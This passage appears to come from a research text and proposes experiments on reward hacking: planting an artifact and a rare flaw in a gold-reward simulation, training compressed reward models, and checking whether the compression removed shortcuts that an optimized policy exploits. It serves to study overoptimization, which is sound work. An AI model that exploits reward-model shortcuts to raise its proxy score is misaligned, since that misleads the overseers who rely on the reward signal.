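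A more direct test would add two features to a gold-reward simulation, an artifact that doesn't affect the gold score and a rare flaw that lowers it. Researchers could train four reward models whose representations drop the artifact, the flaw, both or neither, then optimize the same policy against each one and compare the results at equal KL divergence. The gold scores would show how much dropping the artifact helps and how much dropping the flaw hurts, and counts of each feature in the policy's responses would confirm the cause. Repeating the test with bottlenecks or top-K codes of different strengths would show which feature each method drops first.

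For a compressed reward model without planted features, researchers could collect new gold labels on pairs of responses from the optimized policy. They could then run two checks on the part of the embedding that the compression discarded:

1. Train a classifier to predict the new labels from the discarded part, and test whether adding this part to the compressed representation improves prediction. If it does, the compression lost preference information that now matters.
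2. Restore the discarded part with the weights it had in the original reward head. If this raises the scores of responses that the gold model rates poorly, the compression had removed a shortcut.

The same compression could produce both results, since the discarded part may contain thousands of directions.
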